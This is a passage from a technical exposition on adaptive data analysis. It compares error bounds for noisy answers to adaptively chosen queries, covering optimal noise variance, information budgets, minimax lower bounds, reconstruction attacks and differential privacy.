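This derivation uses only the lemmas of Russo and Zou, who apply them instead to the average absolute error, with noise that grows over time. The squared version gives much more useful numbers, because they show only that the constant in their absolute-error bound is below 36, and with 36 the guaranteed error in the running example would be about 1.6. Their general inequality for the squared error, 1.25σ² + 10σ²I, gives a bound of 99σ² for the empirical answer. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, replace it with the smallest value of σ²(2I − log(1−λ))/λ for λ between 0 and 1, which is 23.7σ². The Gaussian model gives a slightly smaller bound of 20.5σ², because the squared error of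 the empirical answer there is E[b²] plus a remaining variance of at most σ².

### Four figures for the same 400 answers

All these bounds depend on the ratio x = σ²/w². They differ only in how much squared bias, in units of σ², they allow each answer to add.

| Bound on the squared bias | Added by each answer | 400 answers, w² = 20σ² | 400 answers, w² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened step, attained by a one-step attack | x/(1 + x) | 19.05σ² | 200σ² |
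| Information | log(1 + x) | 19.5σ² | 277σ² |
| Information, simplified | x | 20σ² | 400σ² |
| Theorem 3 | x + x² | 21σ² | 800σ² |

When the noise is much larger than the sampling error, x is small and the choice of proof hardly matters, but it matters a good deal with less noise. For w² = σ², the simplified information bound is no better than the guarantee without noise, since an analyst with 400 exact answers can create a squared bias of at most 400σ². Theorem 3 allows a squared bias twice that large.

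The backward argument gives the exact worst case and shows which query attains it, but it relies on weighted sums of jointly Gaussian answers throughout. The information argument needs only sub-Gaussian answers to convert information into a bound on bias. It uses the Gaussian assumption only to bound how much one noisy answer reveals, so it is easier to extend to other data.

### Why extra rounds add so little

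An answer adds Var(R)/(s² + wᵢ²) to f. This amount depends on which queries the analyst has asked but not on the answers she received, so she can work out the most revealing list of queries before she sees any data. Choosing queries adaptively cannot improve on that list.

The best list consists of queries that are uncorrelated with one another, because the analyst learns most from an answer when she knows nothing yet about its sampling error. A follow-up query asks about something she has already partly measured. Suppose she has noisy averages for 200 of the blood tests and then asks for the most harmful score she can build from them. The empirical answer will be too high by about 0.03, but she expects that, so she learns only from the difference between the released answer and her prediction. The reply adds 0.043σ² to the squared bias she can create later, whereas a fresh blood test would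 have added 0.048σ². Her answers help her only at the end, when she chooses the query to report.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their lower bound, which shows that an analyst who adapts only once can cause error of the same order as their upper bound. Liu and colleagues likewise give the same growth rate, k^(1/4)/√n, for two rounds of adaptivity as for k rounds, for bounded queries on arbitrary data with suitably calibrated Gaussian noise. The number of rounds does matter for some other mechanisms. If the number of rounds, r, is known in advance, a different method achieves an error of order r√(log k)/√n, which is far smaller when r is 2 and k is large.

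Rogers and colleagues compared the error from a one-step attack with their upper bound for fully adaptive analysts. They simulated 5,000 records of independent fair ±1 values. The analyst learned how each feature correlated with a target feature, then asked a single adaptive query that combined all the correlations into a prediction of the target. With Gaussian noise, the attack's root-mean-square error was within a factor of 2.5 of the upper bound, even for 50,000 queries. More rounds of adaptive queries could therefore increase the error in that setting by at most that factor. They also attacked Thresholdout, a mechanism that answers from a training set and uses a noisy holdout set only when the two disagree. Attacks with several adaptive queries did about as well as the one-step attack. This is weaker evidence, because the proven bound for Thresholdout is far above the error from any of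 these attacks, and a better attack may exist.

### Which answers the guarantee covers

The bounds are stated for the last query, but they also cover the worst of the earlier ones. An onlooker who knows the population could read the full record of queries and released answers and pick the query whose answer was furthest from the truth. That pick depends on the data only through the record, so it counts as one more adaptive choice, and practically the same bound applies to its bias. Rogers and colleagues use this argument, which they take from Bassily and colleagues, to bound the largest error over all queries. Noise adds a separate error to each released answer. In the running example, the largest of 401 noise values averages about 0.14 in size, so noise contributes more than selection bias to the error in the worst released answer.

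Both proofs bound averages over datasets, which does little to rule out large errors on rare datasets. Feldman and Steinke name this as a drawback of mutual information, which does not give the high-probability bounds that differential privacy provides. Rogers and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to get confidence intervals from the average squared error, but these are wide. In the running example, the typical error of the last empirical answer is at most 0.045, but the 95% interval is ±0.2, which is as large as the worst bias without any noise.

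### When the information bound is too large

A choice can depend heavily on the data and still cause no bias. Russo and Zou give an example in which the analyst uses one statistic to decide which of several others to report. With the blood tests, she could divide the possible averages of the first test into 399 equally likely intervals, assign one to each of the other 399 tests, and report the test whose interval contains the observed average. Her choice contains ln 399, or 6.0 nats, of information about the data, so the information bound allows a bias of 0.035. The true bias is zero because the first test is independent of the others.

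The loss occurs in step 1 of the proof, which drops every empirical answer except the reported one. In this example, all the information concerns the dropped answer. Russo and Zou suggest working directly with the divergence for the reported answer in such cases, and here that divergence is zero. The covariance formula in the Gaussian model also gives the right result, since the reported test has no covariance with the first.

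The bound also depends on which statistics φ contains. Analysts often keep only the biomarkers that vary most between patients and then report their averages. For independent Gaussian measurements, the sample averages are independent of the sample variances. So if φ contains only the averages, the mutual information is zero and the bound correctly gives zero bias, however strongly the choice of biomarkers depends on the dataset.

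The composition lemma does not capture this distinction, because it counts everything the answers reveal about any query. An analyst might ask for the noisy averages of 400 blood tests, then use those answers to choose which of several further tests to report, each independent of all 400. Her choice creates no bias, but the bound would still allow a squared bias of 19.5σ².

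## How much noise should be added?

Adding more noise reduces selection bias but makes every released answer less accurate. Beyond a certain point, the added error outweighs the reduction in bias. In the Gaussian model, we can find that point with a short calculation.

### The best noise variance

Whether the analyst adapts once or at every step, the sampling variance, the noise variance and the squared bias together limit the expected squared error of the last answer to

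σ² + w² + (k−1)σ⁴/w².

The first term does not depend on the noise. The other two always multiply to (k−1)σ⁴, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

w² = √(k−1) σ², with a total of (2√(k−1) + 1)σ².

In Theorem 1, Wang and colleagues add noise with standard deviation (k−1)^(1/4) σ for k queries, so sixteen times as many queries need only about twice as much noise. Smith gives the same scale, about k^(1/4)/√n, for bounded queries on arbitrary data.

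In the running example, the total of 41σ² gives a root-mean-square error of 0.064. The error is about 0.2 with exact answers in the worst case, or with the data split into 401 parts. Noise loses this advantage when there are very few queries. After exact answers to k−1 earlier queries, the squared error is at most (k−1)σ², and the bound with noise is lower only if k−1 is at least six.

The exact amount of noise matters less than one might expect:

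| Noise variance | Squared bias (bound) | Total squared error (bound) | Root-mean-square error (bound) | Squared error from the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ² | 80σ² | 86σ² | 0.093 | 72.5σ² |
| 10σ² | 40σ² | 51σ² | 0.071 | 47.3σ² |
| 20σ² | 20σ² | 41σ² | 0.064 | 40.0σ² |
| 40σ² | 10σ² | 51σ² | 0.071 | 50.7σ² |
| 80σ² | 5σ² | 86σ² | 0.093 | 85.9σ² |

Setting the noise variance four times too high or too low roughly doubles the bound on the squared error, and being off by a factor of two raises it by about a quarter. The last column gives the exact error under an attack in which the analyst asks 400 uncorrelated queries and then the worst-case query. Too little noise is somewhat less harmful under this attack than under the bound, because the bound grows without limit as w² approaches zero, while the attack cannot cause a squared error above 400σ². The best noise variance against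 this attack is 19σ², which is very close to the value given by the simple formula.

The noise level is harder to get right in selective inference, a field that corrects final estimates for the way the analyst selected them. Some of its methods also add Gaussian noise before the selection. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) tried two noise levels for one such method, data carving, on a genetic dataset. The selection could use half of the statistical information at the higher noise level and about 99% at the lower one. Neither level gave both a good selection of genetic variants and powerful tests afterwards.

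The best amount of noise also depends on which error matters. Rogers and colleagues choose it to minimise a bound on the largest error among all answers, rather than the error of the last one. Noise adds more to the largest error than to the last answer's error, because the largest of 401 squared noise values averages about 10w². Minimising 10w² + 400σ⁴/w² instead gives a noise variance of about 6σ², less than a third of the earlier figure.

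### The cost to an analyst who does not adapt

Noise makes the answer it is added to less accurate, and helps only by limiting what the analyst can learn from that answer when she chooses later queries. The first answer has no selection bias, so its squared error is 21σ² with the noise and would be σ² without it. If every answer gets the same amount of noise, the bound on squared error rises to 26σ² at the 101st query and 41σ² at the 401st.

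An analyst who fixed all her questions in advance gets no benefit from the noise. Her answers each have variance 21σ² instead of σ², as if she had 476 records instead of 10,000. A population value of 0.03 would be three standard errors from zero with exact answers, but is only 0.65 standard errors from zero with noisy ones. The mechanism cannot exempt her because it cannot distinguish her from an analyst who adapts. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can feasibly check whether queries are adaptive, since people can open extra accounts, work in groups or read one another's published results.

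An analyst with few questions can recover most of the lost accuracy by repeating them. If the mechanism allows 400 noisy answers and she has only ten questions, she can ask each one forty times and average the answers, which reduces the noise variance from 20σ² to 0.5σ². The mechanism's guarantee still holds, since it covers any 400 queries. The full loss of accuracy therefore affects analysts who have many different questions, and those who share the mechanism with other people and cannot use all the queries themselves.

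### Releasing the last answer without noise

If no query will follow the last answer, that answer doesn't need noise, so the mechanism can release the exact empirical answer. This removes w² from the total and leaves σ² + 20σ² = 21σ², or a root-mean-square error of 0.046. When only the last query is adaptive, the bound is then 21σ² for all 401 answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding no noise at the last step is best against the attack they study. Independent noise would only add variance. Shifting the answer to offset the expected bias does not work either, because in their model the analyst learns the noise distribution before choosing her query, so she can pick the query's sign to make the shift add to the bias.

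Answering the last query without noise does not improve the guarantee for the other answers. If the analyst adapts at every step, the bound for the 400th answer is still 40.95σ².

The exception also applies only if the answer really is the last. In the Gaussian model, one exact answer can add up to σ² to the squared bias of a later query, as much as 21 noisy answers would. That is tolerable once, but if the mechanism treats every answer as the last, the analyst again gets 400 exact answers and the error can reach 0.2. Without the Gaussian assumption, a single exact answer might encode the entire dataset.

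Blind analysis also withholds the exact figures until the end. Stanford News (2015) describes a call by social psychologist Robert MacCoun and physicist Saul Perlmutter for more researchers to use it. A mechanism could likewise release exact answers to all 401 queries after the last question. In the blood-test example, this would reduce the squared error of each of the first 400 answers from 21σ² to σ². But the analyst must decide which results to report before she sees the exact answers. If she picks the most striking of them, she makes another adaptive choice without noise to protect against overfitting.

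### When the number of queries is unknown

The formula for the best noise variance requires k, which an analyst exploring a dataset seldom knows. If the analysis is already written as a computer program, a tool called AdaptFun, built by Liu and colleagues, can calculate an upper bound on its rounds of adaptivity before it runs. This helps the analyst choose between splitting the data and adding noise. The tool can't be used for open-ended exploration, because there is no program to examine.

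Russo and Zou increase the noise with each answer, so the number of queries, k, doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The j-th answer gets noise with variance σ²√j, which is σ² for the first answer, 10σ² for the 100th and 20σ² for the 400th. The squared bias after m answers is at most σ² times the sum of 1/√j for j from 1 to m, or about 2√m σ². The noise in the next answer adds about √m σ². The bound on the total is close to 3√m σ², compared with 2√m σ² when m is known from the start. Russo and Zou state the result for the average absolute error, which is of order σk^(1/4).

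Increasing the noise variance in proportion to the square root of j balances bias against noise. If the variance stayed constant, the bound on the squared bias would grow in proportion to m. If the variance grew in proportion to j, this bound would grow only logarithmically, but the noise in the latest answer would be as harmful as splitting the data.

The next table compares bounds on the squared error, in units of σ², for three policies.

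| Earlier queries | Constant noise, 20σ² | Growing noise, σ²√j | Best constant noise if the number is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 26 | 30 | 21 |
| 400 | 41 | 60 | 41 |
| 1,600 | 101 | 120 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 521 | 300 | 201 |

Growing noise gives much better answers at the start and protects against an exploration that runs far longer than planned. Constant noise of 20σ², designed for 400 earlier queries, has a smaller error bound than growing noise between about 70 and 2,700 earlier queries. At 400 earlier queries, not knowing the number of queries in advance raises the root-mean-square error from 0.064 to 0.077. Multiplying all the growing noise variances by √2 improves the bound slightly, to about 2.8√m σ², but makes the earliest answers less accurate.

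### The information budget

Increasing the noise over time lets the analyst explore indefinitely, but the error slowly rises. If she wants to keep the bias below a fixed limit b, she can use Russo and Zou's information budget as a stopping rule. Their bound gives her a budget of b²/(2σ²) nats, and each answer uses at most σ²/(2w²) nats, whatever the query. She stops when the next answer would exceed the budget, then chooses the result to report. The mechanism can release that result without noise if she asks no further queries.

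A tolerance of 0.045 in the running example gives a budget of 10 nats. With w² = 20σ², each answer uses 0.025 nats, so the budget lasts for 400 answers. With 5σ² it lasts for 100 answers, and with 80σ² for 1,600. The analyst can also mix noise levels, for example by asking 800 questions at 80σ² and then 50 at 5σ². Analysts often want to work this way anyway, exploring with rough answers first and then getting more precise ones for promising leads.

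Dividing the budget by the amount each answer uses gives b²w²/σ⁴ answers. Doubling the number of records, n, halves σ². If w² stays the same, this doubles the budget and halves the amount each answer uses. The analyst can then ask four times as many queries with the same limit on bias, so the number of queries grows with n².

The analyst may choose the noise level for each query after seeing earlier answers. The chain rule for mutual information still applies, because the bound on the information an answer reveals depends on the records only through the history. Differential privacy needs more care, because the existing theorems for adding up privacy losses assume that the analyst fixes the privacy parameters at the start, as *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) notes. The paper defines a privacy filter, a rule that stops the analysis before the losses exceed a budget, and shows that there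 are filters whose guarantees match those of the older theorems up to constant factors.

An analyst who has used up the budget can continue only with new data. Woodworth and colleagues automate this by charging for queries and using the money to buy more records. Their mechanism keeps two datasets and checks whether they give similar answers to each query. If they do, it releases the answer from the first dataset plus a little Gaussian noise, whose size depends mainly on the target accuracy. If they don't, it discards both datasets, buys new ones three times as large, and charges the person whose query caused the disagreement for whatever the existing funds don't cover. With high probability, someone who asks M queries fixed in advance pays at most an amount proportional to log M, while someone who chooses queries based on earlier answers pays at most roughly √M.

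This pricing shifts much of the cost of adaptivity to the people who cause it, but the constants in the guarantee are large. For an accuracy of 0.1, 400 fixed queries could be charged the price of about 67,000 records under the guarantee. The ordinary price of a query is inversely proportional to its position in the sequence, so late users pay far less than the first ones.

### If the guesses for σ² or k are too low

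Suppose the mechanism uses a standard deviation of 0.5 per record when the true value is 1. Its value for σ² is then a quarter of the true one, so it adds noise of only 5σ². As the first table shows, this makes the bound on the squared error 86σ² instead of 41σ². The analyst's own calculation is much further off, because she also uses the wrong σ and gets a bound of 0.032 on the root-mean-square error when the correct bound is 0.093. Her limit on the bias is a quarter of the correct one, because she uses the wrong σ² to calculate both the information used and the bias that this information allows.

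Underestimating k is less serious. If the noise is set for 400 earlier queries and the analyst asks 1,600, the bound rises to 101σ², compared with 81σ² if the noise had been set for 1,600. Underestimating k−1 by a factor of four makes the noise variance too small by only a factor of two, because the best variance is proportional to the square root of k−1. The original bound of 41σ² holds only for the planned number of queries, so the mechanism has to stop or revise the bound when they run out.

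When a query averages a function with values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation per record cannot exceed 0.5, so σ² = 1/(4n) is a safe choice that doesn't require looking at the data. But with this value, the answer to a query about a rare condition may get much more noise than it needs. Feldman and Steinke avoid this by scaling the noise to the spread of each query.

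## Could any other way of answering do better?

The bounds so far apply to a mechanism that adds independent Gaussian noise to every answer. Wang and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model, no other way of adding noise improves on the √k growth of the squared error by more than a constant factor. For bounded queries, a mechanism from November 2026 does better with a method other than adding noise to the sample's average, although its guarantee holds only for very large datasets.

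### The game between mechanism and analyst

Wang and colleagues set up a game with k rounds. In each round, the mechanism announces a noise distribution, the analyst picks a query, and the mechanism releases the answer with fresh noise added from that distribution. The mechanism may choose each round's distribution based on everything that has happened so far, including the exact answers that the analyst never saw.

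The mechanism's score is its largest expected squared error over the k rounds. The *minimax risk* is the lowest score that any mechanism can guarantee against every analyst.

The mechanism must announce the noise before it receives the query, so it cannot add noise only to suspicious queries or return a stored answer when the analyst repeats a query. Wang and colleagues chose this rule to give the analyst more power, but their lower bound therefore covers only mechanisms that follow it.

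### Guess every sign, then ask one query

Theorem 5 of Wang and colleagues puts the minimax risk at √(k−1)σ²/(2√3) or more. The proof pits every possible mechanism against one analyst, who adapts only once:

1. She asks k−1 uncorrelated queries, each with variance σ². Noise with a nonzero mean gains the mechanism nothing here, since she knows the mean and subtracts it.
2. From each released answer she guesses the sign ŝᵢ of the sampling error φᵢ − μᵢ. She picks whichever sign makes the answer more likely under the announced noise.
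3. Her last query has covariance ŝᵢσ²/√(k−1) with the i-th earlier one. This is the sign-weighted score again, and its sampling error is the sum of all the ŝᵢ(φᵢ − μᵢ), divided by √(k−1). Every correct guess pushes it up and every wrong guess pulls it down.
4. If the noise has variance w², with w at least σ, then ŝᵢ(φᵢ − μᵢ) averages at least σ²/(2√3w), whatever the shape of the noise. Wang and colleagues prove this by minimising over all noise distributions at once. The problem is convex, so a feasible solution to its dual problem certifies a lower bound.
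5. The squared bias of the last answer is therefore at least (k−1)σ⁴/(12w²), while each earlier answer has a squared error above w². The product of these two quantities is (k−1)σ⁴/12, so the larger one is at least the square root of that, which is the bound in the theorem.

Adjusting the noise based on earlier queries and answers does not help against this analyst. Lowering the variance increases the leak in step 4 more than raising it by the same amount reduces the leak, so a mechanism that varies its noise leaks more on average than one that keeps it constant.

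In the running example, the theorem gives a lower bound of 5.8σ² on the squared error, while the upper bound for Gaussian noise is 42σ² when every query is adaptive. The corresponding root-mean-square errors are 0.024 and 0.065. Both bounds grow like √k, so they differ by a factor of about seven however many queries she asks. Part of this gap comes from a simplification in step 4. For large w, the true minimum is twice the one stated there, and using it would raise the lower bound to about 11.5σ².

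### Uniform noise hides signs better

Another kind of noise leaks less in step 4 than Gaussian noise does. When w is much larger than σ, the best choice is uniform noise between −√3w and √3w.

Uniform noise leaks less than Gaussian noise of the same variance because its density has a lower peak. For a Gaussian sampling error, the leak, which is the average of ŝᵢ(φᵢ − μᵢ), equals σ² times the total rise and fall of the density of the released deviation. A density with a single peak rises from zero to the peak and falls back to zero, so the leak is 2σ² times the height of the peak. Among all distributions with a given variance, the uniform distribution has the lowest peak. With a lot of noise, the leak is about 0.58σ²/w for uniform noise and 0.80σ²/w for Gaussian noise.

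But this analyst doesn't use the size of each deviation, which is informative near the edges of the uniform noise's range. With w² = 20σ² the noise never exceeds 0.077, so if a released answer is 0.085 above the population value, the sampling error must be at least 0.008. About 20 of the 400 answers deviate by more than the noise alone could explain. In the middle of the range the density is flat and an answer reveals almost nothing about the sampling error, so an analyst who knows this ignores most of the answers and builds her last query from those near the edges.

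| Noise with w² = 20σ² | Signs guessed correctly | Squared bias if she uses signs only | Squared bias if she weights by her best estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 57% | 12σ² | 19σ² |
| Uniform | 55% | 6.7σ² | 47σ² |

Uniform noise does even worse as the number of queries k grows. The squared bias that the analyst can create falls only like 1/w, rather than 1/w², where w is the width of the noise. The squared error therefore grows like k^(2/3) even with the best choice of w.

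If the analyst can weight the earlier queries however she likes, Gaussian noise limits the bias at least as well as any other noise with the same variance w². With any such noise, she can estimate each sampling error by multiplying the released deviation by σ²/(σ² + w²), and this estimate accounts for σ⁴/(σ² + w²) of the error's variance. Her best weights therefore give an expected squared bias of at least (k−1)σ⁴/(σ² + w²). When the noise is Gaussian, this is also the most she can get.

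This also yields a stronger lower bound than Theorem 5. The earlier answers have a squared error of at least σ² + w². The product of the two quantities is (k−1)σ⁴, so one of them must be at least √(k−1)σ², or 20σ² in the running example. If only the last query is adaptive, adding Gaussian noise to the earlier answers and answering the last query exactly guarantees a squared error of at most 21σ², so another method could improve on this only slightly. If every query is adaptive, the gap between 20σ² and roughly 41σ² remains.

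### When the analyst runs out of different queries

Theorem 5 of Wang and colleagues requires k−1 uncorrelated queries with variance σ². For every pattern of k−1 signs, it also requires another query with variance σ² whose covariances with the first k−1 are ±σ²/√(k−1), with signs matching the pattern. With 400 earlier queries, there must be 2⁴⁰⁰ possible last queries, though the analyst asks only one of them. The 400 blood tests meet this condition because every pattern of signs defines a score.

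Noise may be pointless if the analyst can only choose from a small enough list of queries. Suppose the list has a million. The largest squared error among the exact answers to all of them averages at most 30σ², no matter which queries she asks or how many. This is below the 42σ² that Gaussian noise guarantees after 400 queries.

The supply of possible queries can also be infinite but low-dimensional. If every query asks for the average of a weighted sum of the same d independent Gaussian measurements, exact answers keep the expected squared error at or below dσ², as with the 20 measurements earlier. The error bound for noisy answers, about 2√k σ², exceeds dσ² once k passes d²/4, so the √k rate cannot be tight for these queries when k is far above d².

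Theorem 5 requires uncorrelated queries, and there are only d of them, so it doesn't cover k between d and d². Wang and colleagues left this range open but conjectured that the error grows more slowly than √k there and reaches dσ² only when k is exponential in d.

In the game as they define it, however, repetition seems to settle the matter the other way. The analyst asks each of the d measurements (k−1)/d times. Since the mechanism must announce its noise before it sees the query, it cannot repeat the noise along with the query, and averaging the answers cuts the noise variance to dw²/(k−1). Her last query then has a squared bias of at least

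dσ⁴ / (σ² + dw²/(k−1)),

while the earlier answers have a squared error of at least w². Balancing the two at k−1 = d² gives 0.62√(k−1)σ², and for smaller k the constant is higher. With 20 measurements and 400 earlier queries, no announced noise gets the worst squared error below 12.4σ², and exact answers give 20σ². So the error keeps growing like √k up to about d² queries and then levels off near dσ². A mechanism that could return its stored answer to a repeated query would block this version of the attack, and the argument does not cover it.

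### The barrier near n² queries

Other work drops both the Gaussian assumption and the restriction to added noise. In this setting, each query is the average of a function with values between 0 and 1, the mechanism may use its n records in any way, and every answer must be within a fixed distance α of the population value.

Hardt and Ullman's limit of about n³ queries came from this setting. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which is on the order of 100 million queries in the running example. The guarantee for Gaussian noise also stops being useful at that point, because a squared error of 2√k σ² with k = n² is twice the variance of a single record.

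The attack reconstructs the sample. The population consists of N possible records, each with its own secret key, and the analyst knows all the keys. She encrypts her query's value at each record with that record's key, so the mechanism can decrypt only the values at records in its sample. Its answers must therefore depend on those values, and she infers from the answers which records are in the sample.

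The tool for this is a fingerprinting code, which comes from the watermarking of films and software. It gives each customer a slightly different copy, with the differences chosen so that even a pirate copy combined from several customers' copies can be traced to one of those customers. Hardt and Ullman used codes that expose one record in about n² queries, and had to start again for each of the n records. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code. Once it has exposed a record, the analyst excludes that record from later queries and keeps the evidence she has gathered about the others. After order n² queries she knows nearly the whole sample, and she asks a query on which the sample misrepresents the population.

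The result depends on three conditions. The mechanism must be computationally efficient, meaning that it answers each query in time polynomial in n and in d, the number of bits per record. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, must exist, as nearly all cryptography assumes. And the number of possible records, 2^d, must grow faster than any polynomial in n, because a sample much larger than the set of possible records looks almost exactly like the population. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that applies even to mechanisms with unlimited computing power, but it requires records with on the order of n² bits each.

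With unlimited computing power and shorter records, a mechanism can answer far more than n² queries. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) describes one that needs about √(log|X|)·log k/α³ records, where |X| is the number of possible records. This grows only logarithmically with the number of queries k, but the running time is polynomial in |X|, which is 2⁴⁰⁰ when each person gives 400 yes/no answers. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026) quotes a lower bound by Lyu and Talwar of √(log|X|)·log k/α², up to a factor of log(1/α), so the 2015 mechanism left much room for improvement only in its dependence on α.

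### Reweighting the records

For fewer than n² queries, the lower bounds require about √k/α + 1/α² records, while adding noise needs about √k/α². It was an open question whether any mechanism could match the lower bounds. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* shows that a new mechanism does, up to logarithmic factors, with a proof verified in the proof assistant Lean.

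The new error is about the larger of √k/n and 1/√n, whereas adding noise gives k^(1/4)/√n. With n = 10,000 and k = 400 queries, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new error is 0.01 and the error from adding noise is 0.045. Adaptivity adds almost no error until k is about as large as n.

This does not contradict Theorem 5, because the mechanism releases a weighted average of the records rather than the sample's average plus noise. The weighted average can be closer to the population value than the plain average is. For example, the sign-weighted score has an average of 0.16 in the sample and a standard deviation of 1. If the mechanism lowers a record's weight by 16% for every unit of its score, and raises it for negative scores, the weighted average drops to about zero and the false discovery disappears, while the weights stay fairly even.

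Suitable weights exist whenever the answers are differentially private, meaning that they reveal little about any single record. Dividing each record's weight by its Bayes factor, as Shenfeld and Ligett define it, removes the bias. Privacy keeps this factor close to 1, so one set of nearly even weights gives accurate answers to all the queries the analyst actually asked.

The mechanism cannot compute these weights, since they depend on the unknown population, but it can move towards them. It splits the sample into several blocks and keeps a set of weights for each. For every query, it compares the predictions of neighbouring blocks. If two neighbours differ by more than a threshold τ, it adjusts the weights to bring their predictions together and starts comparing again. Once every neighbouring pair is within τ, it releases the first block's prediction plus a little noise. The last block keeps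 equal weights throughout, as a fixed reference for the others.

Each correction brings the weights closer to the ideal ones by an amount of order τ². The ideal weights are nearly even, so only finitely many corrections are possible. Blocks nearer the anchor need fewer corrections and therefore leak less information, which keeps the anchor reliable without a larger sample.

The saving is asymptotic. For an error α and p blocks, the threshold τ is α/(4p), and each block needs at least 1/τ² records, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and a constant. With α = 0.05 and four blocks, 1/τ² alone is about 100,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a dataset of 10,000 records, and plain Gaussian noise remains the better-supported choice.

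### Mechanisms with little or no randomness

All these mechanisms use random numbers. Cohen and colleagues prove their limit for deterministic mechanisms, using an attack by an analyst with unlimited computing power. The attack forces an error above 0.1 within O(n log n) queries with probability at least 9/10.

The attack is easiest to follow for a mechanism that uses only the query's values on its own records. Let the population be uniform over N = 20n points. The analyst keeps a list of every dataset consistent with the answers so far, starting with all Nⁿ possible datasets. Because the mechanism is deterministic, she can work out what it would answer for each dataset on the list.

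She then considers a chain of threshold queries. The first is 0 at every point, the next is 1 at one point, the next at two points, and so on until the last is 1 everywhere. An accurate mechanism must answer close to 0 on the first query and close to 1 on the last. From one query to the next, the answer can change only for datasets that contain the newly added point. The datasets on her list therefore cannot all switch from low answers to high ones at the same step, so their answers must disagree on some query in the chain. She asks that query, and any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the list.

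As the list shrinks, some points may appear in most of the remaining datasets, and adding such a point could switch nearly all the answers at once. She therefore gives these points the value 1 from the start of the chain. There are at most 1.25n of them, which is too few to invalidate the argument.

With n = 10,000, about 1.2 million queries reduce the list to a single dataset, if the mechanism has not erred before then, and the analyst now knows the sample. A query that equals 1 only on the sampled points has the same values on the sample as a query that equals 1 everywhere, so the mechanism has to give both the same answer. The true answer is at most 5% for the first query and 100% for the second.

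A general mechanism can read the whole query, including its values on points outside the sample, and might use those values in place of random numbers. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by hiding each point of the population among a huge number of decoys with random values. They obtained this part of the proof with ChatGPT and checked it themselves. The construction requires a domain of 2^O(n² log n) possible records, so a single record would be more than n² bits long. Few real datasets have records that long, but the theorem settles what is possible in principle.

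Limited randomness only delays the failure. If the mechanism has b random bits, the analyst can list every combination of dataset and bits, and the same attack succeeds within O(n log n + b) queries. A mechanism therefore needs roughly n² random bits to withstand this attack for about n² queries, which it can get by drawing fresh noise for each answer.

Against an analyst with limited computing power, pseudorandom noise generated from the sample itself is enough. The mechanism of Cohen and colleagues divides half of the sample into blocks of records and checks whether the first half of each block comes before or after the second half in alphabetical order. Both orders are equally likely, so each block yields one fair bit. A pseudorandom generator stretches these bits into noise for answering queries on the other half of the sample. If nearly all the records are identical, the mechanism needs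 no noise and reports the query's value at the common record. In practice, therefore, using an ordinary software generator with a secret seed does not weaken the protection, provided that the analyst cannot break the generator.

### When the population resembles a known one

The n² barrier applies to mechanisms that must work for every population, and the attack behind it uses a very unusual population concentrated on a few records with secret keys. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) excludes such populations and exceeds the barrier with an efficient mechanism.

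Huh assumes that the mechanism can draw samples from a known prior distribution and that the population is λ-dense relative to this prior, meaning that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as under the prior. For example, a researcher running a simulation or a designed experiment may know the distribution of the inputs but not each input's yes-or-no label. Pairing inputs from that distribution with coin-toss labels gives a prior, and the true population is ½-dense relative to it.

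The mechanism builds a sketch of the data out of past queries. When a query arrives, it estimates the answer from the sketch, using random draws from the prior, and compares the estimate with the sample's average. If the two differ by at most ε/2, where ε is the error tolerance, it releases the estimate. Otherwise it releases the sample's average, rounded to a multiple of ε/2, and adds the query to the sketch as a correction. Under the density assumption, about 128/(λε²) corrections are enough, however many queries the analyst asks.

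The sample influences the analyst only through those corrections. Once the random numbers are fixed, a short list of each correction's timing, direction and rounded answer determines every query she will ask. There are few enough possible lists that the classical argument for queries fixed in advance covers all of them at once. For T queries and a failure probability of δ, the number of records needed is of order log(T/ε)/(λε⁴) + log(1/δ)/ε².

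The logarithmic dependence on the number of queries is the best possible, but high accuracy can require many corrections. For ε = 0.1 and λ = ½ the limit is about 25,600 corrections, so an analyst with 400 queries could in principle trigger a correction every time and get no benefit from the sketch. The mechanism helps with very long sequences of queries at modest accuracy, and only if the analyst can already simulate a population reasonably close to the real one.

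## What does differential privacy add, and what does it cost?

The bias bounds for Gaussian noise limit averages over datasets. The earliest proofs that noise prevents overfitting gave a stronger guarantee, that with high probability all the answers in the exchange are close to their population values. These proofs used differential privacy, which computer scientists had developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. The added noise can be the same under both approaches. The privacy proofs require bounded data, and they allow large errors at ordinary sample sizes.

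### Hiding one record

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output here is the whole transcript of queries and answers, and the inequality must hold for every analyst. If ε is small, the transcript would have been almost equally likely with someone else's record in place of yours. The second parameter, δ, allows for rare transcripts that reveal more. Curators usually set it to about one in a million, and pure differential privacy sets it to 0.

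The *sensitivity* Δ of a query is the most its empirical answer can change when one record is replaced. For an average over 10,000 records of values between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.0001. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation far above Δ hides such a change well. The *privacy loss*, which measures how well the change is hidden, is the logarithm of the ratio between the released answer's probability densities under the original and changed datasets. For one answer with noise variance w², the loss is Gaussian, with a mean of at most Δ²/(2w²) and a variance of at most Δ²/w².

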